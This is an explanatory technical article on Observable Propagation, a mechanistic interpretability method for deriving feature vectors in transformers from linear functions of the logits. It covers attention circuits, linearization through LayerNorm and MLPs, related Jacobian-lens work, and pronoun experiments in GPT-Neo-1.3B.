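# Observable Propagation: finding feature vectors in transformers from a single measure of the output

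## What an observable is and how it becomes a direction inside the model

Observable propagation (ObProp) is a method for finding the internal signals that drive a particular aspect of a language model's output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. A researcher starts with a measurement of the output, such as how much the model favours " she" over " he" as the next word, and carries it backward through the model's weights to get a direction in the model's internal space.

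Jacob Dunefsky of Yale described the idea on the forum LessWrong on 12 September 2023. That December, he and Arman Cohan, also of Yale, released a preprint, *Observable Propagation* (2023). The International Conference on Machine Learning published the finished paper, *Observable Propagation* (2024), the following July. The method's main attraction is that it needs little data. On the web page *Publications*, Dunefsky describes it as a way to find the direction for a task "using at most a single input".

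### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit of " she" exceeds that of " he" by 2, the model assigns " she" about 7.4 times the probability of " he".

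The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, the open model used for nearly all the published evidence on ObProp, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 24 layers. Each layer's attention heads (16 in GPT-Neo) move information from one token's residual stream to another's. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) then applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. An operation called LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before the attention heads read it and again before the MLP does.

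The model applies one more LayerNorm after the last layer, and then the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the residual stream at the current position into logits. W_U has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized residual stream. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. ObProp relies on the fact that, LayerNorm aside, each term in this sum contributes separately to each logit.

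### Feature vectors and the usual ways of finding them

A feature vector is a direction y in the model's internal space whose dot product with an activation (an intermediate vector the model computes) measures something the model uses. A feature vector for the gender of a name would give a high value at "Judy" and a low one at "Mike".

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers contain such directions, despite their many nonlinear steps, because of their architecture. Much of the information inside a transformer passes through linear maps, as does its final output, and a linear map can only read information that lies along directions that stay the same in every context. They tested a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97. When they replaced the unembedding matrix with a small nonlinear network, the model reached about 95% accuracy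 on validation problems, while a linear readout of the same activations reached about 20%. The linear readout succeeded only in training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

The theorem behind this is weaker than it sounds, because a linear map reads a fixed direction almost by definition. The theorem also doesn't show whether that direction matches any concept a person would recognise. Still, the direction is well defined, and one can compute it from the weights.

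Most researchers instead find feature vectors from data. The oldest tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one (such as "female name" or "male name"), and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The trained weights are the direction. Producing the labels takes work. A subtler problem is that a probe picks up any direction that separates the labels in the data, even if later layers ignore it.

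A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Training one takes a very large number of activations, and someone must then work out what each direction represents. Saurez and colleagues cite evaluations in which these directions did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks. Dunefsky and Cohan motivate ObProp by arguing that existing methods require large amounts of labelled data. This criticism applies more to probes than to autoencoders, but both need many activations, whereas ObProp starts from the weights.

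### Writing a question as a vector

An observable is a linear function of the logits, given by a vector n with one entry per logit. Its value is the dot product n·v, where v is the vector of logits. The observable for subject pronouns, n_subj, has 1 in the position for " she", −1 in the position for " he" and 0 in the other fifty thousand or so positions. (The space before each word is part of the token.) Its value is therefore the logit of " she" minus the logit of " he".

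Interpretability researchers had been using logit differences to score their experiments for years. Dunefsky treated the difference as a vector that can be multiplied by the model's matrices. The term "observable" comes from quantum mechanics, where it also refers to a linear map that represents a kind of measurement.

An observable can involve more than two tokens. For example, one that compares feminine with masculine pronouns can assign 1 to " she" and " her" and −1 to " he" and " him". Its value is the logarithm of the ratio of P(she)·P(her) to P(he)·P(him), so it multiplies the probabilities within each group rather than adding them. No observable exactly captures the total probability of a feminine pronoun, because that probability is not a linear function of the logits.

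Observables whose entries sum to zero are safer than others. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor n_subj, but it does change an observable that consists only of the logit of " she". A change in that observable therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's predictions have changed. An observable also concerns only one choice of next token, so a question about a whole paragraph of output, such as whether an answer is true, has to be reduced to a choice between particular tokens before ObProp can be applied.

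### Carrying the question back through a matrix

Suppose part of the model is a linear map, which takes an input x and returns Wx for some matrix W. Then for any observable n on the output,

n·(Wx) = n^T W x = (W^T n)^T x = (W^T n)·x

where the superscript T marks the transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. On the left, one runs the map and measures the output. On the right, one measures the input directly with the vector y = W^T n. The two numbers agree for every x, so y is the feature vector for n, and nobody had to run the model to get it. If the map also adds a constant vector b, the value gains a fixed amount n·b and the direction stays the same.

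Applying the step to the unembedding matrix gives W_U^T n_subj, which is the row for " she" minus the row for " he". The more the final residual stream points along this vector, the higher the logit for " she" is relative to " he". Saurez and colleagues use the same construction without calling it an observable. They define a feature that the unembedding matrix can read as a weighting of the vocabulary.

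The algebra is one line long, and parts of it were in use before ObProp. Researchers had computed such products for single tokens to rank neurons by how strongly each one pushes toward a given word. Others had searched a fixed set of directions for the one closest to a token. Both methods chose from existing candidates, whereas ObProp computes a direction from the observable itself, and that direction may not line up with any single neuron.

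### Attention heads, one at a time and in chains

An attention layer is not linear, but a large part of it is. Leaving out LayerNorm and constant terms, the layer updates the residual stream of token j like this:

new x_j = x_j + Σ_h Σ_i a_h(i, j) W_OV,h x_i

The sums run over the heads h and over the tokens i up to and including j. The attention weight a_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that head h gives to token i when it updates token j. For each head, these shares are positive and add up to 1. The matrix W_OV,h transforms the residual stream of token i into what the head writes to token j. It is the product of two smaller matrices. In GPT-Neo, the value matrix W_V compresses 2,048 numbers to 128, and the output matrix W_O expands them again.

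Each attention head has two circuits. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit determines the attention weights, and so which tokens the head reads from. It is nonlinear because it compares the residual streams of two tokens at a time and passes the scores through a softmax. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit is a single matrix, W_OV, that determines what the head copies from those tokens.

ObProp treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. What remains is linear in x_i, and the basic step applies to it. Information from token i goes through W_OV and then through W_U, so the feature vector for the head is

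y = (W_U W_OV)^T n

and token i contributes a(i, j) times y·x_i to the observable. Since the attention weight only scales the result, the direction y is the same in every sentence.

A model with two vocabulary tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream shows the arithmetic. Let W_U be the identity matrix, let n = (1, −1), and let W_OV have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The transpose of W_OV has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by n gives the feature vector y = (2, 0). For a token with x = (3, 5), the forward calculation gives W_OV x = (11, 5), so the observable is 11 − 5 = 6. The dot product with the feature vector gives the same value, y·x = 2·3 + 0·5 = 6. If the head gives this token an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is 3. The feature vector also shows that the second entry of x has no effect on the observable, which is hard to see from the forward calculation.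 That entry raises both logits equally, so it cancels in the difference.

Heads also work in sequence: one head writes into a token's residual stream, and a head in a later layer reads what it wrote. For an earlier head A and a later head B, the feature vector along this path is

y = (W_U W_OV,B W_OV,A)^T n

and longer chains just add matrices on the right. (The order here follows the paper. Dunefsky's LessWrong post has the matrices the other way round.) To continue the example, put in front of the first head another whose matrix swaps the two entries of a vector. The feature vector becomes (0, 2), and the same token x = (3, 5) now scores 10 before attention weights. Along this path the first entry is the irrelevant one. A head can therefore have quite different feature vectors for the same observable, depending on where its output goes next, and a researcher who looks only at its direct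 effect on the logits can miss what it contributes.

The number of paths grows quickly with their length. GPT-Neo has 384 heads, which form 70,656 ordered pairs in different layers and more than eight million chains of three. ObProp can compute the direction for any given path with a few matrix products, but someone has to choose which paths to examine.

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. An appendix to *Observable Propagation* mistakenly describes this as a change to the QK circuit alone, but the value matrix is half of the OV circuit. The formulas above still hold, because each head keeps its own output matrix and so has its own W_OV, the product of that matrix and the shared W_V. However, the feature vectors of all the heads in a group lie in the same small subspace, spanned by the rows of the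 shared value matrix. Some similarity between their directions is therefore built into the architecture and is weak evidence that the heads do similar work.

### What fixed attention leaves out

ObProp treats the attention weights as fixed, so it cannot explain them. If we add a second token with x = (−1, 4) to the example above, its y·x is −2. When the head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention and the second 0.1, the observable is 5.2. With the weights reversed, it is −1.2. The model's preference flips even though the feature vector and both tokens are the same.

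*Observable Propagation* says that the method misses induction heads for this reason. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again. A head in an earlier layer has added information about the previous token to each token's residual stream, so the vector at "Quill" contains information about "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's QK circuit matches the current token against this information and attends to "Quill". The OV circuit then copies "Quill" to the output.

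With the logit of "Quill" as the observable, ObProp would return a direction for this head that means roughly "the token here is Quill". That is correct but nearly useless, because the interesting part of the mechanism is finding the right position to read from. The earlier head would also be missing from the chain formula for this mechanism, because its output influences where the induction head attends, and a product of OV matrices covers only what heads copy.

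Dunefsky and Cohan reply that the OV circuit is where the information that separates one token from another resides. There is a good deal to this. Take two prompts that are identical except for one name, so that x becomes x′ at that position and the attention weight on it goes from a to a′. The change in what the name contributes through a given head is

a′(y·x′) − a(y·x) = a y·(x′ − x) + (a′ − a) y·x′

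The first term on the right is what the feature vector explains, and the second comes from the shift in attention. If a head attends about equally to every name, the second term is small and the feature vector accounts for almost everything. Prompts that put different names into a fixed template, like those Dunefsky used for pronouns, probably come close to this.

The reply does not hold in general. As the toy model showed, a head can change the output just by dividing its attention differently between two tokens whose own vectors have not changed. The QK circuit matters more when the answer depends more on how a sentence is arranged, for instance on which of two people is the subject. In the LessWrong post, Dunefsky expressed high confidence in the method's account of OV circuits in models without MLPs, but was openly uncertain about how much of a transformer one can understand without the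 QK circuit.

The gap also matters in practice. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies heads whose OV circuits turn words into their opposites. It warns that such a head may never attend to the relevant words in a real text, while a head with an unpromising OV circuit may matter through its effects on later heads. To check, its author disabled the heads one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average, and measured how much worse the model did. ObProp needs the same kind of check. In GPT-Neo, head 18::11 (layer 18, head 11) looks important for pronouns based on the weights, but turns out not to be.

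Dunefsky's post also suggested generalising observables from linear functions of one vector to functions of several tokens' vectors that are linear in each. The attention score before the softmax already has this form. For tokens j and i it is x_j^T W_QK x_i, where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. If we fix x_j, the score has a feature vector in x_i, which is W_QK^T x_j. But this direction changes with x_j, so there is no single vector to find and study.

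Others have built similar methods with sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) treats the QK circuit as a function of pairs of learned features, one from each token. It traces an output, such as a logit, back through the OV circuits, selects the attention weights that mattered, and then traces the corresponding attention scores back through the QK circuit to the features behind them. The forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* multiplies about 16,000 autoencoder features by the query, key and value matrices of one layer of Google's Gemma 2 to describe the QK and OV circuits in terms of features. Both methods take more resources than ObProp because they need autoencoders trained on a great many activations.

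Dunefsky's list of publications includes no paper on observables of several tokens. In the next project listed there, Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda replaced each MLP with a wider, more readable substitute called a transcoder.

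## Carrying an observable through the nonlinear parts

The formulas for attention heads leave out the LayerNorms and the MLPs. Neither is linear, so no fixed matrix can carry an observable back through them. ObProp replaces each one with its first-order approximation near a chosen point, a step known as linearization. If g(x) is the value of an observable on the output of a nonlinear function, then for inputs x near x_0,

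g(x) ≈ g(x_0) + ∇g(x_0)·(x − x_0)

The gradient ∇g(x_0) lists how fast g changes with each entry of x. It is the only part of the formula that multiplies x, so it replaces W^T n as the feature vector. This feature vector is less reliable the more the gradient changes from one input to another. The gradient's direction hardly changes for LayerNorm but can change a great deal for an MLP.

### The algorithm

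ObProp works backward along one path through the model's attention heads and MLPs. It starts with y = W_U^T n. At each attention head it replaces y with W_OV^T y, and at each nonlinear function f it replaces y with the gradient of y·f(x) at a chosen x_0. The y that remains at the start of the path is the feature vector. For n_subj and the path from head 6::6 to head 13::11, the steps are:

1. Multiply n_subj by W_U^T.
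2. Take the gradient through the final LayerNorm.
3. Multiply by the transposed W_OV of head 13::11.
4. Take the gradient through the LayerNorm in front of that head.
5. Multiply by the transposed W_OV of head 6::6.
6. Take the gradient through the LayerNorm in front of that head.

The result is a direction in the residual stream as it enters layer 6. The calculation uses the chain rule and resembles the backpropagation that trains neural networks, but ObProp holds the attention weights constant and follows one path instead of summing over all of them. Interpretability researchers had already used such gradients to speed up experiments that swap activations between prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan treat the gradient as a direction worth studying in itself.

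### LayerNorm barely turns a vector

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides the result by its length. Let d be the number of entries, I the identity matrix and **1** the vector of all ones. The matrix P = I − (1/d)**11**^T does the subtraction, so

LayerNorm(x) = Px / ‖Px‖

The model then multiplies by √d and by a learned weight for each entry, and adds a constant vector. Without those extras, the gradient of n·LayerNorm(x) is

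(1/‖Px‖) P Q n, where Q = I − (Px)(Px)^T / ‖Px‖²

P removes the part of a vector that lies along **1**, Q removes the part that lies along Px, and the rest is unchanged. Adding the same number to every entry of x or stretching Px doesn't change the output of LayerNorm, so the gradient has no component along either direction.

Losing two of GPT-Neo's 2,048 dimensions changes a randomly chosen vector very little. Such a vector has on average 1/2,048 of its squared length along any given direction, so it loses about a thousandth of its squared length to P and Q together and turns by about 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees.

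Theorem 1 of *Observable Propagation* puts a bound on this. If n is normally distributed, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and d is at least 8, then the expected angle θ between n and the gradient satisfies

E[θ] < 2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

At d = 2,048 the bound is about 0.044 radians. The paper's appendix gives this figure but misstates the dimension as 512, which would double the bound. The bound is a little loose because the proof adds the turns from P and Q together, although the two directions are perpendicular.

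The theorem relies on the assumption that n is drawn from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. A real observable gives one particular vector, which could be an exception. For example, the gradient would be zero if n pointed exactly along Px. Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and present the theorem as motivation for their measurements. They computed feature vectors for three tasks with and without the LayerNorm gradients. The angle between the two versions was 0.036 radians for telling C code from Python, 0.045 for political parties and 0.066 for subject pronouns.

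Two of those angles are above the bound, one only slightly. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that the pronoun vector turns more because its path goes through several LayerNorms. The theorem also leaves out the learned weights, which can turn a vector if they differ from entry to entry. Even so, the largest angle is less than four degrees, so for GPT-Neo, at least, someone who needs only the direction can ignore the LayerNorms. Newer models such as Llama 3 use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average and so removes only one direction. Its bound is about 0.022 radians at the same dimension.

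### Why length depends on the input

The factor 1/‖Px‖ changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Before applying its learned weights, LayerNorm scales every input to the same length. Adding a vector of length 1 to a residual stream of length 10 therefore changes the output about ten times as much as adding it to one of length 100. The factor depends on the activations, so the weights alone don't determine it.

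Dunefsky and Cohan approximate the gradient as (√d W/‖x‖) n, where W is the diagonal matrix of learned weights and ‖x‖ is a typical input length for that LayerNorm. On their 600 pronoun prompts, the average input length varied widely between layers, so a single value would not suit the whole model.

A researcher can rank heads by importance without computing the LayerNorm scaling factors. A head's contribution depends on y·x, and the magnitude ‖x‖ of x cancels the 1/‖x‖ that the LayerNorm before the head introduces into y. The final LayerNorm scales every head's direct contribution by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking either.

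### MLPs and the choice of a point

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. In GPT-Neo there are 8,192 entries, or neurons, in the middle. The gradient step turns y into

W_in^T D W_out^T y

where D is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at x_0. The weights fix everything except D. But D can change both the length and the direction of the result, since a different input can turn some neurons' slopes up and others' down.

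The function tanh(x − 1) shows how a gradient can mislead, depending on where it is taken. The function rises from −1 to 1, crosses zero at x = 1 and is nearly flat far from there. Its slope is 1 at x = 1 but about 0.0013 at x = 5. A researcher who took the gradient at x = 5 would conclude that x has almost no influence on the output, although moving x from 5 to −3 takes the output from nearly 1 to nearly −1. The gradient at x = 1 correctly shows that x has a strong influence, but the linear approximation there, x − 1, overstates the size of the effect. It predicts 4 at x = 5, where the output is nearly 1.

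Dunefsky and Cohan therefore look for a point where the observable is zero. For " her" against " him", they take one input with a woman's name, where the MLP's output gives a positive value, and one with a man's name, where it gives a negative value. Because an MLP is a continuous function, the value must cross zero somewhere on the straight line between the two inputs. They find such a point with an optimization program and take the gradient there. They reason that the gradient at the boundary between the two answers is less likely to be saturated and more likely to reflect the MLP's behaviour on a larger scale.

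This rule of thumb is sensible but not guaranteed to work. An MLP that favours " her" for every name, but more strongly for women's names, has no zero between the two inputs. The point on the line may also be an activation the model never produces. With many neurons, a zero can also fall where the function is nearly flat. For example, tanh(x + 5) + tanh(x − 5) goes from about −2 at x = −10 to about 2 at x = 10. At x = 0 the two neurons are saturated in opposite directions, so their outputs cancel and the slope is only about 0.0004.

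The early evidence on MLPs was also weak. In preliminary experiments in 2023, Dunefsky compared MLP feature vectors for subject and object pronouns and found a cosine similarity of about 0.60. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The two observables already have a similarity of about 0.57 just after the unembedding matrix, before ObProp carries them through any layer. The MLP vectors therefore showed little sign of a shared gender feature, whereas those from the important attention heads showed a clear one. Dunefsky suggested that a better choice of x_0 might help, or that cosine similarity might be the wrong way to compare directions that hold only locally. The MLPs may also handle the two pronouns differently. Dunefsky and Cohan later compared three vectors with trained probes, but all three came from attention heads, so the comparison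 didn't test the MLP vectors.

### How much data "without data" means

Dunefsky and Cohan describe ObProp as using "almost no data", and the amount depends on what one wants from it:

| Goal | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Direction for one attention head | The weights alone |
| Length of a feature vector | One forward pass, to estimate the LayerNorm gradients |
| Feature vector for an MLP | Two inputs that give the observable opposite signs |
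| Choice of a path | A pair of prompts with opposite answers |

The last two need a little labelled data, since someone has to know which name should favour " her" and which should favour " him".

Choosing a path takes more computation than data. Dunefsky and Cohan use path patching, which measures the effect of swapping activations along a path. They find the components with the largest direct effects on the output, extend each path backward by one component, keep the extended paths with the largest effects, and repeat. GPT-Neo has 408 heads and MLPs, so a search that keeps ten paths may test up to about 4,000 extensions in each round. The result also depends on the pair of prompts, so a path that matters for one pair of names in one sentence might not matter for other names or in another sentence.

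### Transcoders and exact linear maps

Dunefsky kept working on MLPs. In 2024 he and several colleagues used MLP gradients to trace features from sparse autoencoders back to their causes. The transcoders that followed later that year learn to reproduce an MLP's output while keeping only a few of their neurons active at a time. Each neuron i reads the input along a direction e_i and writes to the output along a direction d_i. Carrying a vector y back through a transcoder gives

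Σ_i (d_i·y) e_i

where the sum runs over the active neurons. The input decides which terms appear, but the weights fix each term. A researcher can therefore list in advance every direction that could matter for an observable, and then check which ones are active on a given prompt. The price is training on a great many activations, and the transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces.

Other methods remove the approximation error for one input at a time by writing the model's whole forward pass as a single linear map that depends on the input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods. Researchers showed in 2025 how to compute this map by treating certain parts of the model as constants when taking the gradient. The map reproduces the model's output exactly.

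For example, one common activation function multiplies its input z by a gate, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 2 the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the gate at 0.88, the function becomes multiplication by 0.88, which reproduces the output exactly. But the true slope at z = 2 is 1.09, because raising z also increases the gate. The frozen map therefore accounts for the output on this input, but predicting the effect of a small change in z takes the ordinary gradient. ObProp needs a direction that also works on other inputs, and a map that is exact on one input doesn't guarantee that.

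### Averaging over many prompts

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic chose a different compromise, averaging the gradient over many prompts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each of a function's outputs changes with each of its inputs. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at that layer to the residual stream at the end of the model. They average it over token positions, including effects on later tokens, and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, which gives one matrix J per layer.

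The lens turns an activation h into a ranked list of words by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's usual final steps. The words show what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each token has its own lens vector, which is its row in W_U J. If w_she and w_he are the rows of W_U for the two pronouns, then

J^T w_she − J^T w_he = J^T (w_she − w_he) = J^T W_U^T n_subj

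The lens vector for " she" minus the lens vector for " he" is therefore n_subj carried back through the average Jacobian, J. This is the basic step of ObProp, with J in place of the matrices for a single path. J combines all the paths from that layer to the output, so the lens vector describes a direction's overall effect, whereas an ObProp vector describes its effect through a particular chain of components.

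The lens also needs fairly little data. In tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues looked for words that the model must work out to reach an answer but doesn't say. With as few as 10 prompts in the average, the lens found these words more reliably than two older methods. One of them, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to intermediate activations, which amounts to using W_U^T n as the feature vector at every layer. Removing Jacobian lens directions also changed the model's answers more. However, the readouts were mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

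In one of their variants, they stopped gradients from flowing through the QK circuits, which holds the attention weights fixed. The lens worked about as well, and its directions sometimes had larger causal effects. This supports treating attention as constant when looking for directions, as ObProp does, though an average over many prompts provides little evidence about tasks in which attention determines the answer.

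The Jacobian lens and ObProp share a precursor in 2023 work by Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians over a few examples to approximate relations such as which instrument a musician plays. Gurnee and colleagues relate their averaging to that work, and Dunefsky and Cohan discuss it as related to their own.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, came even closer to using observables. They chose sets of words for doubt and for certainty, carried each word's vector back through the average Jacobian, and subtracted the certainty average from the doubt average. At each layer, the result is an observable carried back to that layer, with positive weights on the doubt words and negative weights on the certainty words. The weights differ from layer to layer because they rescale the vectors along the way. Pushing activations along these directions could make a model hesitate over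 simple questions.

### When the average misrepresents its parts

Averaging Jacobians can hide large differences between them. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, using texts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to recipes. They compared the matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and found that the average Jacobian didn't look like a typical individual one.

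Ostrow and colleagues also worked out that a direction has a strong effect in the average Jacobian if its effect is large in individual contexts, stays steady across later tokens and is similar from one context to another. If a direction raises " she" relative to " he" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it matters in every context. A gradient from a single context would find this direction but have the wrong sign in half of all contexts. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the theory mostly predicted the order in which the lens ranked directions. They haven't yet tested those predictions in large language models.

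The mismatch in singular values matters less for a single observable. Averaging can distort singular values because they are not linear functions of a matrix, but carrying n_subj back is linear, so J^T W_U^T n_subj is exactly the average of the vectors that the individual contexts would give. Those vectors could still point in different directions and cancel. One could check this by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the individual ones. A ratio near 1 would mean that a single direction works for almost every context, and a ratio near 0 would mean that none does. The same check would work for ObProp's MLP vectors, which currently depend on a rule of thumb for choosing x_0.

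## Comparing feature vectors, and the test on pronouns

A feature vector in GPT-Neo is a list of 2,048 numbers, which mean little on their own. Dunefsky and Cohan therefore use three quantities calculated from the vectors alone, which they tested on pronouns. A vector's length suggests how much a head matters for an observable. The cosine similarity of two vectors suggests whether two tasks depend on the same information. The coupling coefficient predicts how one observable's value changes with another's.

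### Length

Before attention weights, a head contributes y·x = ‖y‖ ‖x‖ cos θ to the observable, where θ is the angle between the feature vector and the input. If we know nothing about the inputs, we have no reason to expect one angle rather than another, so our best guess is that heads with longer feature vectors contribute more. (The lengths here leave out the scaling factor of the LayerNorm in front of the head, which cancels.)

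This guess can fail if the head pays little attention to the tokens that matter, or if it attends to them but gets the same value from all of them. For example, if y·x is 50 for both "Judy" and "Mike", the head pushes the model toward " she" after either name, so it cannot explain why the model treats the two names differently.

### The coupling coefficient

Suppose a head has feature vectors y1 and y2 for two observables, and some input x gives a high value of x·y1. What should we expect x·y2 to be? Theorem 2 of *Observable Propagation* answers this for inputs that have a fixed length s and a fixed value x·y1 = k, but are otherwise equally likely to point in any direction. The average is

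E[x·y2] = k (y1·y2) / ‖y1‖²

The fraction (y1·y2)/‖y1‖² is the coupling coefficient from y1 to y2, written C(y1, y2).

The proof takes two lines:

1. Write x = (k/‖y1‖²) y1 + z, where z is perpendicular to y1.
2. Every direction of z is as likely as its opposite, so z averages to zero, and taking the dot product of the rest with y2 gives the formula.

The same split gives the range. The length of z is √(s² − k²/‖y1‖²), and the part of y2 perpendicular to y1 has length ‖y2‖ sin θ, where θ is now the angle between y1 and y2. So x·y2 lies between

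k C(y1, y2) ± ‖y2‖ sin θ √(s² − k²/‖y1‖²)

Suppose y1 = (2, 0, 0), y2 = (1, 1, 0), and x has length 3 with x·y1 = 4. The first entry of x must be 2. The squares of the other two entries add up to 9 − 4 = 5, so the second entry lies between −√5 and √5. Since x·y2 is the sum of the first two entries, its range is 2 ± √5, or about −0.24 to 4.24. The coupling coefficient is 2/4 = 0.5, so the average of x·y2 is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A high value for the first feature therefore doesn't guarantee a positive value for the second.

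The coefficient also equals cos θ ‖y2‖/‖y1‖, so it combines the angle with the ratio of the lengths. Unlike cosine similarity, it depends on the order of the vectors, so in the example C(y2, y1) is 1 rather than 0.5. The product of the coefficients for the two orders is cos² θ.

In 2,048 dimensions, the range is much wider than the usual spread. For two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.988, the highest that Dunefsky and Cohan found, and an input with a typical value of x·y1, the range extends about seven times the average value in either direction. The standard deviation is only about 15% of the average, because z rarely points straight along the one direction that matters. The average is therefore a useful prediction if inputs are spread evenly, although the theorem's limits guarantee very little.

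### Prompts and patching

The pronoun experiment extends work by Chris Mathwin and colleagues on how GPT-2 small, a model about a tenth the size of GPT-Neo-1.3B, predicts " she" or " he". Dunefsky and Cohan studied the same prediction with n_subj and added an observable for object pronouns, n_obj, which compares " her" with " him".

The researchers wrote three templates for each observable. One for subject pronouns was "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't", and one for object pronouns was "This is a present for [NAME]. Tomorrow, I'm gonna give it to". They filled each template with the 100 most common traditionally male and 100 most common traditionally female names that GPT-Neo represents as a single token, which gave 600 prompts per observable.

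They used path patching to find out which heads actually mattered. We run the model once with "Judy" and once with "Mike" and record every head's output. We then take the final residual stream from the "Judy" run, replace head 17::14's contribution with its contribution from the "Mike" run, and calculate the logits again. The change in n_subj is the head's direct effect. Later heads still receive the original output, so this leaves out any effect 17::14 has through them.

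Path patching also works for longer paths. To test the path from 6::6 to 13::11, we swap the output of 6::6 only in the copy of the residual stream that 13::11 reads. We then recalculate 13::11 and send its new output straight to the logits. The swapped outputs come from real runs of the model, so they include any changes in attention between the two names, which makes path patching a fair test of a method that ignores those changes.

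A greedy search for longer paths extends only the most promising ones backward from the output, so it can miss paths whose effects cancel. If a late head receives one signal that raises n_subj by 3 and another that lowers it by 3, its direct effect is zero, so the search drops the head in the first round and finds neither signal.

### Three hits and a false alarm

The three heads with the largest patching effects were all among the four with the longest feature vectors:

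| Head | Length, n_subj | Patching effect, n_subj | Length, n_obj | Patching effect, n_obj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 236.2 | 5.00 | 159.2 | 2.95 |
| 13::11 | 186.4 | 3.05 | 145.0 | 1.89 |
| 15::13 | 145.4 | 1.20 | 112.3 | 1.86 |
| 18::11 | 237.3 | under 0.59 | 157.0 | under 0.37 |

The effects are in logits. The table gives upper limits for head 18::11 because it wasn't among the top four heads for either observable when ranked by patching.

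This is far better than chance. Two random lists of four from GPT-Neo's 384 heads would share three or more heads less than once in 500,000 tries. Length also puts the three successful heads in the right order for both observables, but it predicts the size of the effects poorly. For n_subj, the vector of 17::14 is 1.6 times as long as 15::13's, but its effect is more than four times as large. The results for the two observables are also not independent successes, since their feature vectors at these heads are nearly parallel.

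Head 18::11 has the longest vector for n_subj but hardly affects the answer. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that its QK circuit may be responsible, because the head could copy gender information very effectively but may not attend to the name. Plotting its attention weights on these prompts would show whether that is true.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) describes a similar case in GPT-2 small. It splits each head's OV matrix into singular directions and studies them on the same kind of subject-pronoun prompt. A singular direction is one of the simple parts that add up to a matrix. Each part reads the input along one fixed direction, writes along another, and has a singular value that measures its strength. The leading part of head 11::7 writes toward words such as " herself" and " her", and its singular value, 22, is more than twice that of any other gender direction the paper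 lists. But it did almost nothing to separate the two pronouns, because it was strongly active for both, with an average activation of 0.755 on prompts that called for " he" and 0.774 on prompts that called for " she".

That activation combines the token vectors with the attention weights. The head might attend to the name and get the same value for both genders, or it might attend mostly to other words. A large number in the weights shows what a head could do, but you have to run the model to see whether the head does it. Length is most useful for making a shortlist, and in this experiment it would have cut 384 candidates to four.

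### Testing the coefficients on ordinary text

To test the coupling coefficient, Dunefsky and Cohan ran GPT-Neo on about a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. At each token, they recorded the dot products of the activation with a head's n_subj vector and with its n_obj vector. They fitted a line to predict the second dot product from the first. If the coefficient is right, it should match the slope of the line.

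Theorem 2 doesn't say how well the line should fit, but a similar calculation does. If the entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and the same variance σ², then

Cov(x·y1, x·y2) = σ² y1·y2 and Var(x·y1) = σ² ‖y1‖²

The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, which equals C(y1, y2). The share of variance that the line explains, r², is the covariance squared divided by the product of the two variances, which equals cos² θ. The "cosine squared" column below contains the squares of the published cosine similarities. The other figures are Dunefsky and Cohan's results.

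| Head | Coupling coefficient | Fitted slope | Cosine similarity | Cosine squared | Measured r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| 15::13 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| 13::11 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.819 |

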